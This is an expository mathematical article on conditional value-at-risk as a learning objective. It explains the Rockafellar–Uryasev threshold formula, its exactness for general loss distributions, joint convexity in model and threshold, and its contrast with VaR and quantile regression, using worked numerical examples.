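# The Rockafellar–Uryasev reformulation of conditional value-at-risk as a convex learning objective

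## Conditional value-at-risk and the basic terms

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures risk as the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. It comes from finance, where the loss is money lost on a portfolio, and is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk or superquantile. In machine learning, the loss measures how badly a model does on one example. Minimising CVaR fits the model to its worst cases instead of to all cases equally.

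CVaR owes much of its popularity to a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which expresses the CVaR of a decision as the minimum, over one extra threshold variable, of an ordinary expected value. The paper, published in a journal in 2000, covered only losses with a continuous distribution. They postponed the general case because even the definition of CVaR becomes awkward there. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, gave a general definition and proved that the formula still holds. This matters for learning because a learner works from a finite sample, and the losses on a finite sample have a discrete distribution.

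Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, point out that ν-SVM, a classification method from 2000, in effect minimises the CVaR of its loss, though not under that name. They also note that later work on reinforcement learning and fairness uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula directly.

### Why average the worst cases

Training normally minimises the mean loss. Suppose a model faces ten equally likely cases and its losses on them, in order of size, are

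0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9.

The mean loss is 2.8. A second model loses exactly 3 on every case, so a learner that minimizes only the mean picks the first model, although its worst loss is three times as large. Curi and colleagues describe this as accepting occasional large losses on difficult examples to do well on average.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on what the losses represent. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, give the examples of a patient dying, an investor going bankrupt and a robot breaking. In each case the process ends, so later good results cannot make up for the loss. The large losses may also fall on the same people each time. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, motivates CVaR by noting that a small average loss can coexist with large losses on rare or poorly represented groups. If 95% of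 users have a loss of 0.1 and the other 5% have a loss of 10, the mean is 0.595, while the CVaR of the worst 5% is 10. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, make the same argument for tail-risk measures in general.

CVaR is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least the chosen fraction of the population, so a learner does not have to know in advance which group is badly served. A group of exactly that size at worst consists of exactly the worst cases, and a larger group has to include milder ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) applies this property to changes between versions of an AI agent system, where one constraint on the tail covers every subgroup above a given probability. Smaller groups can exceed this bound, as in the list above, where the single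 case with loss 9 is worse than the average of the worst two.

Because a loss varies both with the input and, for a given input, with the outcome, one can either compute CVaR for each input and average the results or compute a single CVaR over the whole population. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) argues against averaging per-input CVaRs in safety-critical uses, because a mild tail at one input can offset a severe tail at another, and because estimating them requires the distribution of outcomes at each input, which learners usually lack. Population CVaR allows no such offsetting, because high losses enter the tail whether they are spread across many inputs or concentrated on one that the model always mishandles. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), which deals with predictions that feed into decisions, also takes CVaR across training examples, calls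 this standard practice, and proves that population CVaR is never smaller than the average of the per-input CVaRs.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

For fixed model parameters w and a randomly drawn example z, the loss L = ℓ(w; z) is a random variable. Its distribution depends on w, and VaR and CVaR are summaries of that distribution. F(t) denotes the probability that L is at most t, and the tail mass τ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of worst cases of interest.

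Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − τ:

VaR = min { t : F(t) ≥ 1 − τ }.

Eight of the ten losses above are at most 4 and only seven are at most 3, so with τ = 0.2, VaR is 4.

CVaR is the average loss over the worst τ of the probability mass. Here that is the worst two of ten cases, so CVaR is (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5. The constant model has a CVaR of 3, so it is much better by this measure.

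Sorting and averaging is this simple only when τ picks out a whole number of cases. With τ = 0.25, the tail holds two and a half cases out of ten, so CVaR counts the 9 and the 6 in full and gives the 4 half weight: (9 + 6 + 2)/2.5 = 6.8. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this splitting the atom, where an atom is a single value with positive probability. Their 2002 paper defines CVaR as the mean of a tail distribution, whose distribution function is 0 below VaR and (F(t) − (1 − τ))/τ from VaR upwards. This formula removes the bottom 1 − τ of probability and rescales the rest to total 1. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give an example with six equally likely losses and τ = 5/12, where the top two losses get weight 2/5 each and the third gets 1/5.

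Many papers on learning define CVaR more briefly as the mean of the losses at or above VaR, including those by Soma and Yoshida, Curi and colleagues, and Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*). This gives the same answer for continuous losses. But on the ten losses with τ = 0.2 it gives (4 + 6 + 9)/3, about 6.33, because it includes the 4, which lies outside the worst fifth. The error does little harm in those papers because they go on to compute with the threshold formula, which gives the correct 7.5.

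VaR and CVaR respond very differently to the size of the extreme losses. If the 9 becomes 90, VaR stays at 4, while CVaR rises from 7.5 to 48. With the original losses, lowering τ from 0.2 to 0.19 raises VaR from 4 to 6 but CVaR only from 7.5 to about 7.58. CVaR equals the mean, 2.8, when τ = 1, and the largest loss, 9, when τ is below 0.1.

VaR does not depend on the size of losses in the far tail, which is sometimes an advantage. Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR estimates are statistically more stable, and that CVaR can do worse than VaR on new data if the model of the tail is poor. This matters in learning because the tail has the fewest examples. CVaR's advantage is that it is coherent, which means it has four properties. If one loss is never larger than another, its CVaR is no larger either (monotonicity). Adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to CVaR (translation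 invariance). Multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies CVaR by that number (positive homogeneity). The CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs (subadditivity), a property that VaR lacks.

The literature has no settled notation. Some papers specify the tail mass and others the confidence level, which is 1 minus the tail mass. Papers use α for either quantity, and also for the threshold. In Mansouri's notation, where τ is the tail mass and η is the threshold (the extra variable in the formula), the main papers translate as follows.

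| Work | Tail mass τ | Threshold η |
|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999 preprint | 1 − β | α |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002 | 1 − α | ζ |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | 1 − α | C |
| Soma and Yoshida | α | τ |
| Curi and colleagues | α | ℓ |
| Mulumudi and colleagues | α | θ |
| Futami and Fujisawa | 1 − α | τ |
| Mansouri | τ | η |

The rows for Soma and Yoshida and for Futami and Fujisawa are the ones to watch, because τ there is the threshold.

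### Terms from convex optimisation

The guarantees for learning with CVaR come mostly from convex optimisation. A small example illustrates the basic terms. A learner chooses one number w between 0 and 4 as its guess for an outcome z, which is 0, 1 or 4 with equal probability. The loss is |w − z|.

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. On a line, the convex sets are the intervals, such as [0, 4]. A function is convex if the straight segment joining any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For example, |w − 4|, which has a V-shaped graph, is convex, but a function with a W-shaped graph is not. Convexity is useful because every local minimum is then a global one, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

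A subgradient at a point is the slope of a straight line that touches the graph there and nowhere rises above it. Where the function is smooth, the only subgradient is the usual derivative. The function |x| has no derivative at 0, the bottom of its V-shaped graph, and every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient there.

A function has Lipschitz constant G if moving w by some distance changes the value by at most G times that distance, so its graph is nowhere steeper than G. For example, |w − 4| has constant 1. For convex functions, Soma and Yoshida use the equivalent condition that no subgradient is longer than G. The diameter D of a set is the largest distance between two of its points, here 4. Projection sends a point outside the set to the nearest point inside it, so a step that lands on 5.5 goes back to 4. Many results also assume that the loss lies in a range [0, B], and B is 4 in the toy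 problem.

Stochastic convex optimisation means minimising an expected loss over a convex set using only independent samples from the distribution, where the loss on each example is convex in w. A learner's excess risk is the risk of the model it returns minus the lowest risk attainable in the set. In the toy problem, the mean loss is lowest at w = 1, where it is 4/3. A learner that returns w = 2 has a mean loss of 5/3, so its excess risk is 1/3. If the risk is instead CVaR with τ = 1/3, it equals the largest of the three losses. This is lowest at w = 2, where it is 2. At w = 1 it is 3, so the excess risk there is 1.

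### Why direct minimisation looks hard

Stochastic convex optimisation is a mature subject, but CVaR as defined above does not fit it, partly because the worst cases depend on the model. In the toy problem, the largest loss comes from the outcome 4 at w = 1 and from the outcome 0 at w = 3. The switch happens at w = 2, where CVaR is lowest. A learner therefore cannot pick out the hard examples once and train on those. Rockafellar and Uryasev give the same warning about their 2002 method for finite lists of losses, since the order of the losses can change with the decision.

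The other reason is that CVaR is not written as the expectation of a fixed per-example loss. In a mean over n examples, each contributes its own loss divided by n, regardless of the others. In CVaR, an example's weight depends on the other losses. If the 9 among the ten losses is replaced with a 0, the worst two become 4 and 6, CVaR drops to 5 and VaR to 3. The example with loss 4 had no weight in the average before and now has half, though its loss is unchanged. Futami and Fujisawa identify this dependence as the reason standard generalisation arguments, which swap one example at a time and assume the others' contributions stay the same, do not carry over directly. Mulumudi and colleagues describe the same coupling in statistical terms, with an error in estimating the quantile contributing to the error of the tail average.

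It also prevents a learner from estimating CVaR from one example at a time. That method works for a mean because the expected loss of a single random draw is the mean. The CVaR of a single draw is the loss of that draw, whatever τ is, so averaging over single draws from the ten cases gives the mean of 2.8, not the CVaR of 7.5.

Rockafellar and Uryasev gave a similar reason in 1999 for not minimising CVaR directly. CVaR is defined in terms of VaR, which often behaves badly as the decision changes. Their formula makes the threshold a variable that the learner chooses together with w. Once both are fixed, each example again contributes an amount that does not depend on the others.

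## The threshold formula and why it is exact

Let L be a loss with finite mean and let τ be a tail mass below 1. The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev is

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊]/τ },

where η ranges over all real numbers and (x)₊, the plus function, equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With η fixed, an example with loss ℓ contributes η + (ℓ − η)₊/τ, its lifted loss. The expectation of the lifted loss is the lifted objective, written H(η) below. The model parameters stay fixed in what follows, so L has a single distribution, though a learner eventually minimises over the model as well.

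*The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2011) interprets formulas of this kind as a trade-off between a certain cost and an uncertain remainder. Suppose someone facing the loss L sets aside η and pays a penalty of 1/τ for every unit by which the loss exceeds η. With τ = 0.2, the penalty is 5 per unit. Setting aside one more unit costs 1 and saves 5 whenever the loss overshoots, so it lowers the expected cost as long as the chance of an overshoot is greater than one in five. The η with the lowest expected cost is therefore the point where the chance of an overshoot drops to τ, which is the VaR. The proof makes this argument precise.

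### The slope in the threshold

Consider a single loss ℓ. As η rises, (ℓ − η)₊ falls at rate 1 until η reaches ℓ, and then it stays at 0. So if η moves up to a slightly larger η′, the change in (L − η)₊ divided by the distance moved is −1 when L is at least η′, 0 when L is at most η, and something in between when L lands strictly inside the gap. The probability of landing inside the gap goes to 0 as η′ approaches η. Taking expectations gives

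right-hand slope of H at η = 1 − P(L > η)/τ.

The same argument from the other side gives

left-hand slope of H at η = 1 − P(L ≥ η)/τ.

The slopes differ only where the loss takes the value η with positive probability, and there the graph of H has a kink.

Neither slope ever decreases as η grows, so H is convex. Far to the left the slope approaches 1 − 1/τ, which is negative, and far to the right it approaches 1. H therefore comes down, possibly runs flat for a while, and goes up again. A threshold minimises H exactly when the left-hand slope is at most 0 and the right-hand slope is at least 0, that is, when

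P(L > η) ≤ τ ≤ P(L ≥ η).

The left inequality is equivalent to F(η) ≥ 1 − τ, and VaR is by definition the smallest number that satisfies it. VaR also satisfies the right inequality, because P(L > t) > τ for every t below VaR, and letting t increase to VaR gives P(L ≥ VaR) ≥ τ. So VaR is the smallest minimiser. The minimisers form a closed, bounded interval from VaR to the infimum of the points where F exceeds 1 − τ, which Rockafellar and Uryasev call the upper VaR. The interval has positive length only when F equals 1 − τ from VaR up to the upper VaR, which means that the loss has zero probability of falling strictly between them.

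### The value at the minimum

It remains to show that H(VaR) is the CVaR. By definition, CVaR is the mean of the tail distribution, whose distribution function from VaR upwards is (F(t) − (1 − τ))/τ. Under that distribution the loss exceeds t with probability

1 − (F(t) − (1 − τ))/τ = P(L > t)/τ.

If a random variable never falls below a, its mean is a plus the area under its exceedance probability to the right of a. Applying this rule to the tail distribution with a = VaR shows that CVaR is VaR plus 1/τ times the area under P(L > t) to the right of VaR. By the same rule, that area is E[(L − VaR)₊], so CVaR = VaR + E[(L − VaR)₊]/τ = H(VaR).

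This argument does not require a continuous distribution or a loss that is convex in the model parameters. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 proof establishes the slopes in full but covers only briefly the calculation of the value, which is written out in their 2011 report.

Rockafellar explains in *The Convex Analysis of Random Variables* how the threshold formula arises from a convex conjugate. The function E[max(L, η)] is convex in η, and its slopes are given by the distribution function F. Its conjugate at a slope p is the largest value of pη − E[max(L, η)] over all η. Since max(L, η) = η + (L − η)₊, setting p = 1 − τ makes this expression equal to −τH(η), so the conjugate at 1 − τ is −τ times the smallest value of H. The conjugate also equals −τ times the CVaR, so dividing by −τ shows that the CVaR is the smallest value of H, which is the threshold formula.

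### The ten losses again

For the losses 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, the lifted objective takes these values:

| η | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H(η) with τ = 0.2 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 9 |
| H(η) with τ = 0.25 | 11.2 | 9 | 7.6 | 7 | 6.8 | 7 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 9 |

With τ = 0.2, every threshold from 4 to 6 gives 7.5, the average of the two worst cases. Two of the ten losses lie above any η from 4 up to just below 6, so the slope there is 1 − 0.2/0.2 = 0. With τ = 0.25, the slope is −0.2 just before 4 and 0.2 just after it, so 4 is the only minimiser. The value there is 6.8, the same number we got by sorting the losses and splitting the third-worst case.

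For a finite list of losses, H is piecewise linear and its pieces join at the losses, so one of the losses always minimises it. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that this makes H easy to minimise by line search or linear programming, and that doing so gives the CVaR without first computing the VaR. They add that minimising τη + E[(L − η)₊] instead gives the same minimisers and avoids dividing by a small τ.

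When the minimiser is not unique, the 2002 paper's rule for finding the VaR of a finite list of losses can give the upper VaR instead. The rule takes the highest loss that does not exceed the returned threshold. If the solver returns 5, the rule correctly gives 4. But the solver may also return 6, the right end of the interval, and the rule then gives 6.

A learner that needs only CVaR can ignore this ambiguity, because every point of the interval gives the same value. The difference between VaR and CVaR is clearer in sampling. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, consider ever larger samples from a distribution whose quantile is not unique. If the ten losses are the population and τ = 0.2, the loss ranked at the edge of the worst fifth of the sample does not converge, because with probability 1 it is at most 4 infinitely often and at least 6 infinitely often.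 The average of the worst fifth still converges to 7.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev give a general reason from optimisation theory, which is that the minimum value of a problem behaves much better than the set of points that reach it. Here CVaR is the minimum value, and VaR is an endpoint of the set of minimisers.

### Keeping the threshold between 0 and B

In the formula, η can be any real number, but for losses in [0, B], restricting η to [0, B] gives the same minimum. For each example, the lifted loss η + (ℓ − η)₊/τ has slope 1 − 1/τ in η below ℓ and slope 1 above it, so it falls until η reaches ℓ and rises afterwards. Since ℓ lies in [0, B], moving a negative η up to 0 or an η above B down to B cannot increase the lifted loss.

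When the loss lies in [0, B], clipping η to that interval never increases the lifted loss on any example, for any model. This is stronger than saying that the best threshold lies in [0, B], and it means that clipping works for the population and for any sample, throughout training. Methods that project onto a bounded set need η to be restricted in this way. Without a known bound on the loss, the minimisers still form a bounded interval for each distribution, but a learner cannot specify in advance a range that contains it.

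Without further knowledge of the losses, the threshold range cannot be narrower than [0, B]. If a model has loss c on every example, its VaR is c at every tail mass, and H has its only minimum at η = c. Since c can be any number from 0 to B, every threshold in that range is the only minimizer for some loss distribution.

The endpoints η = 0 and η = B also give crude upper bounds on the CVaR that require only the mean and the range of the losses. The lifted objective is E[L]/τ at η = 0 and B at η = B, so the CVaR is at most the smaller of the two. For the ten losses with τ = 0.2, the bounds are 14 and 9.

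### Distributions with ties

When F has no jumps, as the 2000 theorem assumed, the left and right slopes of H are equal. H is then differentiable, with derivative (F(η) − (1 − τ))/τ, and its minimisers are the solutions of F(η) = 1 − τ. The probability of a loss at or above VaR is exactly τ, so CVaR is the mean loss given that the loss is at least VaR.

All of this fails for the ten losses with τ = 0.25. F jumps from 0.7 to 0.8 at the loss 4, so no η solves F(η) = 0.75, and H has no derivative at its minimum. The conditional mean also has two candidates, 19/3 (about 6.33) for the losses that are at least 4 and 7.5 for the losses above 4. Neither is the average over the worst quarter, because the first covers three tenths of the cases and the second two tenths. Rockafellar and Uryasev call them lower and upper CVaR, respectively.

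The 2002 paper repaired each part by replacing the derivative with one-sided slopes, the equation for η with a pair of inequalities, and the conditional mean with the mean of the tail distribution as the definition of CVaR. The minimisation formula did not change. According to the paper, the missing piece was an understanding of what the formula's value represents when the distribution has jumps. The paper adds that no such formula holds for the lower or upper CVaR.

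The correct value is a weighted average of VaR and upper CVaR. The weight on VaR is (F(VaR) − (1 − τ))/τ, which here is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 6.8. Small changes in τ show how differently the three averages behave:

| Tail mass τ | Minimisers of H | Mean of losses at least VaR | Mean of losses above VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.58 |
| 0.2 | 4 to 6 | 6.33 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
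| 0.25 | 4 | 6.33 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 3 to 4 | 5.5 | 6.33 | 6.33 |

The minimisation formula explains why CVaR changes continuously with τ, while the conditional means stay constant over a stretch of tail masses and then jump. For a fixed η, the expression η + E[(L − η)₊]/τ is a straight line when plotted against 1/τ. CVaR is the lower envelope of these lines, so it is a concave function of 1/τ and cannot jump. Between τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.3 the line for η = 4 is the lowest, and CVaR equals 4 + 0.7/τ. Acerbi and Tasche derive the same continuity by writing CVaR as an integral, the average of the VaRs at all tail masses from 0 to τ. For τ = 0.25, the VaR is 9 over the first 0.1 of tail mass, 6 over the next 0.1 and 4 over the last 0.05, so the average is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2)/0.25 = 6.8, which matches 4 + 0.7/0.25.

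The jumps in the conditional means also make the measure incoherent. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two bonds that never default together. Suppose each bond loses 100 on default and defaults with probability 4%, and τ = 0.05. One bond alone has a VaR of 0, so the mean of its losses at or above VaR is its ordinary mean, 4. The pair loses 100 with probability 8%, so its VaR and its conditional mean are both 100. This exceeds 8, the sum of the two bonds' conditional means, which violates subadditivity. The threshold formula gives 4/0.05 = 80 for one bond, with the minimum at η = 0, and 100 for the pair, with the minimum at η = 100, which is well under the two bonds' sum of 160. The mean of losses strictly above VaR is undefined for the pair, since no loss exceeds 100.

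This situation is common in machine learning. A classifier that scores 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer has a loss distribution of the same shape as that of a single bond. If its error rate is e, the lifted objective H is e/τ at η = 0 and 1 at η = 1. H is linear between these points, so the CVaR is the smaller of the two values. With an error rate of 4% and τ = 0.05, the CVaR is 0.8, while the mean of the losses at or above VaR is 0.04 and the mean of the losses above VaR is 1.

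Acerbi and Tasche independently proved the threshold formula for general distributions. They avoid the word "conditional" because, in general, no event defined by the size of the loss has CVaR as its conditional mean. Their proof relies on facts about quantiles that appeared in the exercises of a 1967 statistics textbook.

### Reweighting the cases

CVaR also has a description with no threshold in it. Let Q be a set of weights on the cases, all at least 0 and at most 1/τ, with E[Q] = 1. Then

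CVaR = max over such Q of E[QL].

Such a Q is the density of an alternative distribution relative to the original one, so it says how many times likelier each case becomes. With n equally likely cases, the alternative distribution can put a probability of at most 1/(nτ) on any one of them. Rockafellar and Uryasev list this set of densities in their 2011 report, where it comes out of the general theory of conjugate functions. A direct derivation takes one line. For any allowed Q and any η,

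E[QL] = η + E[Q(L − η)] ≤ η + E[Q(L − η)₊] ≤ η + E[(L − η)₊]/τ.

The equality holds because E[Q] = 1. The first inequality holds because Q ≥ 0 and L − η is at most its positive part, and the second holds because Q ≤ 1/τ. So no reweighted mean exceeds the lifted objective at any η.

The gap closes when both inequalities are equalities, which requires Q to be 0 where L < η and 1/τ where L > η. Where L = η, Q can take any allowed values that bring the total to 1. Such a Q exists when P(L > η)/τ ≤ 1 ≤ P(L ≥ η)/τ, which is also the condition for η to minimise H. So at a minimising threshold, some reweighting reaches H(η), and the two descriptions give the same number.

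With τ = 0.25, the weight on each of the ten cases is capped at 0.4. The best reweighting puts 0.4 on the 9, 0.4 on the 6 and the remaining 0.2 on the 4, which gives 3.6 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 6.8. The tied value is split here because only 0.2 of the total weight is left for it, whereas the tail distribution had to include the split in its definition.

Any threshold gives an upper bound on CVaR and any allowed reweighting gives a lower bound, which is why the threshold formula is a minimum and the reweighting formula is a maximum. In the example, the two conditional means fall on either side of CVaR. Equal weights on the losses 4, 6 and 9 are 1/3 each, below the cap of 0.4, so their mean, 6.33, is a lower bound. Equal weights on 6 and 9 alone are 1/2 each, above the cap, so the lower bound does not apply, and their mean, 7.5, is above CVaR.

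The minimum form is usually more convenient for learning, because training already minimises over the model, and adding η gives a single minimisation over both. The maximum form makes training a minimax problem, which minimises the weighted loss over the model and maximises it over the example weights. Curi and colleagues use this form, with a sampler that learns which examples to draw more often.

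The reweighting form makes some properties of CVaR easy to see:

- The earlier bound on the mean loss of a group with probability g, at least τ, follows from the weights 1/g inside the group and 0 outside, which are allowed because 1/g is at most 1/τ.
- Subadditivity holds because the weights that are worst for a sum of two losses are also allowed for each loss separately, and can do no more than match the worst weights for each.
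- A higher loss cannot lower the CVaR, since no weight is negative. Adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to every reweighted mean, because the weights average to 1.

The bound on groups need not be tight when cases cannot be divided. Among ten equally likely cases, a group with probability at least 0.25 must contain at least three, and the worst three have an average loss of 6.33, while the CVaR is 6.8. Acerbi and Tasche study this gap between CVaR and the largest group average, which they call the worst conditional expectation. They prove that there is no gap when the loss has a continuous distribution, and that modelling the same losses on a richer probability space, where events can split the tied cases, always removes it.

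### The difference from quantile regression

The threshold formula resembles quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978 to fit a chosen quantile of an outcome instead of its mean. Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss, which charges undershooting and overshooting at different rates. For the quantile at level 1 − τ, the pinball loss of a threshold η against a value L is

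pinball = (1 − τ)(L − η)₊ + τ(η − L)₊.

The exact relation between the two is

lifted loss = pinball/τ + L.

Substituting L = η + (L − η)₊ − (η − L)₊ into L + pinball/τ cancels the terms in (η − L)₊ and gives (L − η)₊ the coefficient (1 − τ)/τ + 1 = 1/τ, so L + pinball/τ = η + (L − η)₊/τ. Acerbi and Tasche use a version of this identity to connect CVaR with the textbook facts about quantiles. Rockafellar and Uryasev include it in their 2011 scheme, which pairs CVaR with a rescaled version of Koenker and Bassett's error measure.

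For a fixed model, the extra term L does not involve η. Minimising the lifted objective over η is then the same as minimising the expected pinball loss over η, and both return a quantile of the loss. That is all the two methods share. When the model can change, L changes with it, and dropping the term changes the problem. Taking expectations in the identity and minimising over η gives

smallest expected pinball loss = τ × (CVaR − mean loss).

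On the ten losses with τ = 0.2, the CVaR is 7.5 and the mean is 2.8, so the minimum pinball loss is 0.2 × (7.5 − 2.8) = 0.94. A learner that minimised the pinball loss of its own losses would therefore shrink the gap between the CVaR and the mean. A model that loses 100 on every example has a pinball loss of 0, the lowest possible, but a CVaR of 100.

Quantile regression avoids this mistake because it applies the pinball loss to the outcome, not to a loss. The fitted model takes the place of the threshold and can vary with the inputs. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that with a sufficiently rich class of models, the fitted model follows the conditional quantile of the outcome at each input. The threshold in the CVaR formula, by contrast, is one number for the whole population, measured in units of loss.

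Quantile regression and CVaR minimisation give different answers in the earlier toy problem, which has a single guess w for an outcome z of 0, 1 or 4. Quantile regression at level 0.75 returns w = 4, the smallest number that z is at or below at least three quarters of the time. Minimising the CVaR of |w − z| with τ = 0.25 returns w = 2, which makes the largest miss as small as possible. The corresponding threshold is also 2, but it is the size of a miss and equals the guess only by coincidence.

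## Joint convexity in the model and the threshold

The threshold formula gives the CVaR of one fixed model, but a learner also has to choose the model. In the second theorem of their 2000 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that minimising over w and η together finds the same best models as minimising CVaR over w, whether or not the loss is convex. They also showed that the joint problem is convex if every loss ℓ(w; z) is convex in w and the allowed set of models is convex. Below, H(w, η) is the lifted objective with the model allowed to vary.

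### One minimisation instead of two

For each w, the smallest value of H(w, η) over η is CVaR(w). Minimising this over w as well gives the smallest value of H over all pairs, so

min over w of CVaR(w) = min over (w, η) of H(w, η).

A pair (w, η) minimizes the joint objective exactly when w has the lowest CVaR in the allowed set and η lies between that model's VaR and upper VaR. This follows from the threshold formula alone, so it holds for every loss distribution with finite mean.

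In the toy problem of guessing an outcome of 0, 1 or 4, CVaR with τ = 1/3 is lowest at w = 2, where CVaR and VaR are both 2. The joint minimum of H is therefore 2, reached only at (2, 2).

The lifted objective H(w, η) is never below CVaR(w), so if a learner finds a pair (w, η) whose objective is within ε of the minimum, the CVaR of w is within ε of the lowest possible. The learner can then discard η. The converse fails because a good model can be paired with a bad threshold. At w = 2 and η = 0, for example, the lifted objective is 5, although w = 2 is the best guess.

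Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the joint minimisation on a problem with a known answer. If portfolio losses are normally distributed, τ is at most 0.5 and the return constraint is binding, then minimising variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same portfolio. They computed this portfolio for three assets: the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company stocks. They then drew random returns and minimised the sampled lifted objective over the portfolio and the threshold together. With τ = 0.05 and 20,000 draws, the estimated CVaR was 0.1172, against an exact value of 0.1159. The portfolio was further off, with 49% in the S&P 500 compared with 45% in the exact solution. With 5,000 draws that share was 58%, but the estimated CVaR was within 0.6% of the exact value. They noted that CVaR changes little when the positions change near the optimum, so a sample can estimate the minimum value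 much more accurately than the portfolio that attains it.

### Proof of convexity

Take one example z, two pairs (w₀, η₀) and (w₁, η₁), and the pair (wₛ, ηₛ) that lies a fraction s of the way from (w₀, η₀) to (w₁, η₁). The loss is convex in w and η enters linearly, so

ℓ(wₛ; z) − ηₛ ≤ (1 − s)(ℓ(w₀; z) − η₀) + s(ℓ(w₁; z) − η₁).

The plus function never decreases, so applying it to both sides preserves the inequality. It is also convex, so on the right-hand side it can move inside the weighted average:

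(ℓ(wₛ; z) − ηₛ)₊ ≤ (1 − s)(ℓ(w₀; z) − η₀)₊ + s(ℓ(w₁; z) − η₁)₊.

Dividing by τ and adding ηₛ, the same weighted average of η₀ and η₁, gives the convexity inequality for the lifted loss. Averaging over examples preserves the inequality, so H is jointly convex for the population and for any sample. *Decision Aware Origin-Destination Demand Estimation with Structurally Constrained Data* (Wang, Fan and Royset, 2026) gives a shorter version of the argument, in which (ℓ − η)₊ is convex because it is the larger of two convex functions, ℓ − η and 0.

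The convexity of CVaR in w follows. Let η₀ and η₁ be the VaRs of the models w₀ and w₁. Then

CVaR(wₛ) ≤ H(wₛ, ηₛ) ≤ (1 − s)H(w₀, η₀) + sH(w₁, η₁) = (1 − s)CVaR(w₀) + sCVaR(w₁).

This is an instance of partial minimisation, the general rule that minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a convex function of the other. Convexity in each variable separately is not enough. For example, η² − 2wη is linear in w for fixed η and convex in η for fixed w, but its minimum over η is −w², which is concave.

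The reweighting form of CVaR gives a second proof that CVaR is convex in w. For each fixed set of weights, the reweighted mean loss is convex in w because no weight is negative. The allowed weights do not depend on w, so CVaR is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore convex.

Wang and colleagues also give a subgradient of CVaR in w, which is the average of the examples' subgradients under the reweighting that attains the CVaR. This reweighting puts the maximum weight on losses above the optimal threshold, none on losses below it, and the remaining weight on losses equal to it. With these weights, the η component of the subgradient of H is zero, so the w component is a subgradient of CVaR.

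In the toy problem at w = 2, the losses for outcomes 0 and 4 both equal the threshold and have slopes 1 and −1 in w. The loss for outcome 1 is below the threshold, so that outcome gets weight 0. The weights on the tied outcomes must add up to 1, so the subgradients of CVaR at w = 2 are all the numbers from −1 to 1. This range includes 0, which confirms that w = 2 minimizes CVaR.

### Dropping the assumptions

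If z always takes the same value, each model's loss is constant and CVaR equals ℓ(w; z) for every τ. The lift therefore cannot make a non-convex loss convex. For example, ℓ(w) = | |w| − 1 | has a W-shaped graph with minima at −1 and 1. Its lifted loss is 0 at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), but 1/τ at their midpoint (0, 0). More generally, the lifted loss of an example is jointly convex only if ℓ is convex, because minimising the lifted loss over η gives back ℓ, and partial minimisation preserves convexity.

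CVaR can be nonconvex in the model parameter w even when the mean loss is convex. Suppose w lies in [−1, 1] and two equally likely examples have losses |w| and 2 − |w|. The mean loss is 1 for every w. With τ = 0.5, CVaR is the larger of the two losses, 2 − |w|, which is highest at w = 0 and lowest at w = ±1.

The allowed set must also be convex. Suppose the learner in the toy problem may choose only w = 0 or a value from 3 to 4. Minimising CVaR and minimising H still give the same answer, w = 3, where the largest loss is 3. But w = 0, where the largest loss is 4, is now isolated from the other choices, so a method that starts there and moves in small steps cannot reach w = 3.

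The proof also relies on the plus function being nondecreasing. The pinball loss from quantile regression, applied to the model's own loss, lacks this property because it also penalizes losses below the threshold. With ℓ = w² and η = 1, the pinball loss is 0 at w = −1 and w = 1 but τ at w = 0, so it is not convex in w. The lifted loss is 1 at all three points. Adding τℓ to the pinball loss gives τ times the lifted loss, which restores convexity.

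### Value-at-risk is not convex

VaR can fail to be convex even when every loss is linear in w. Suppose the two earlier bonds, each of which loses 100 with probability 4%, now default independently. An investor holds a share w of one and 1 − w of the other, and τ is again 0.05.

A single bond still has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 80. An equal mix loses nothing with probability 0.9216, loses 50 with probability 0.0768 and loses 100 with probability 0.0016. The probability of no loss is now below 95%, so VaR is 50. The worst 5% consists of a 0.0016 probability of losing 100 and a 0.0484 probability of losing 50, so CVaR is (0.16 + 2.42)/0.05 = 51.6.

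For a share w of at most one half, VaR is 100w and CVaR is 80 − 56.8w. Both are symmetric about w = 1/2.

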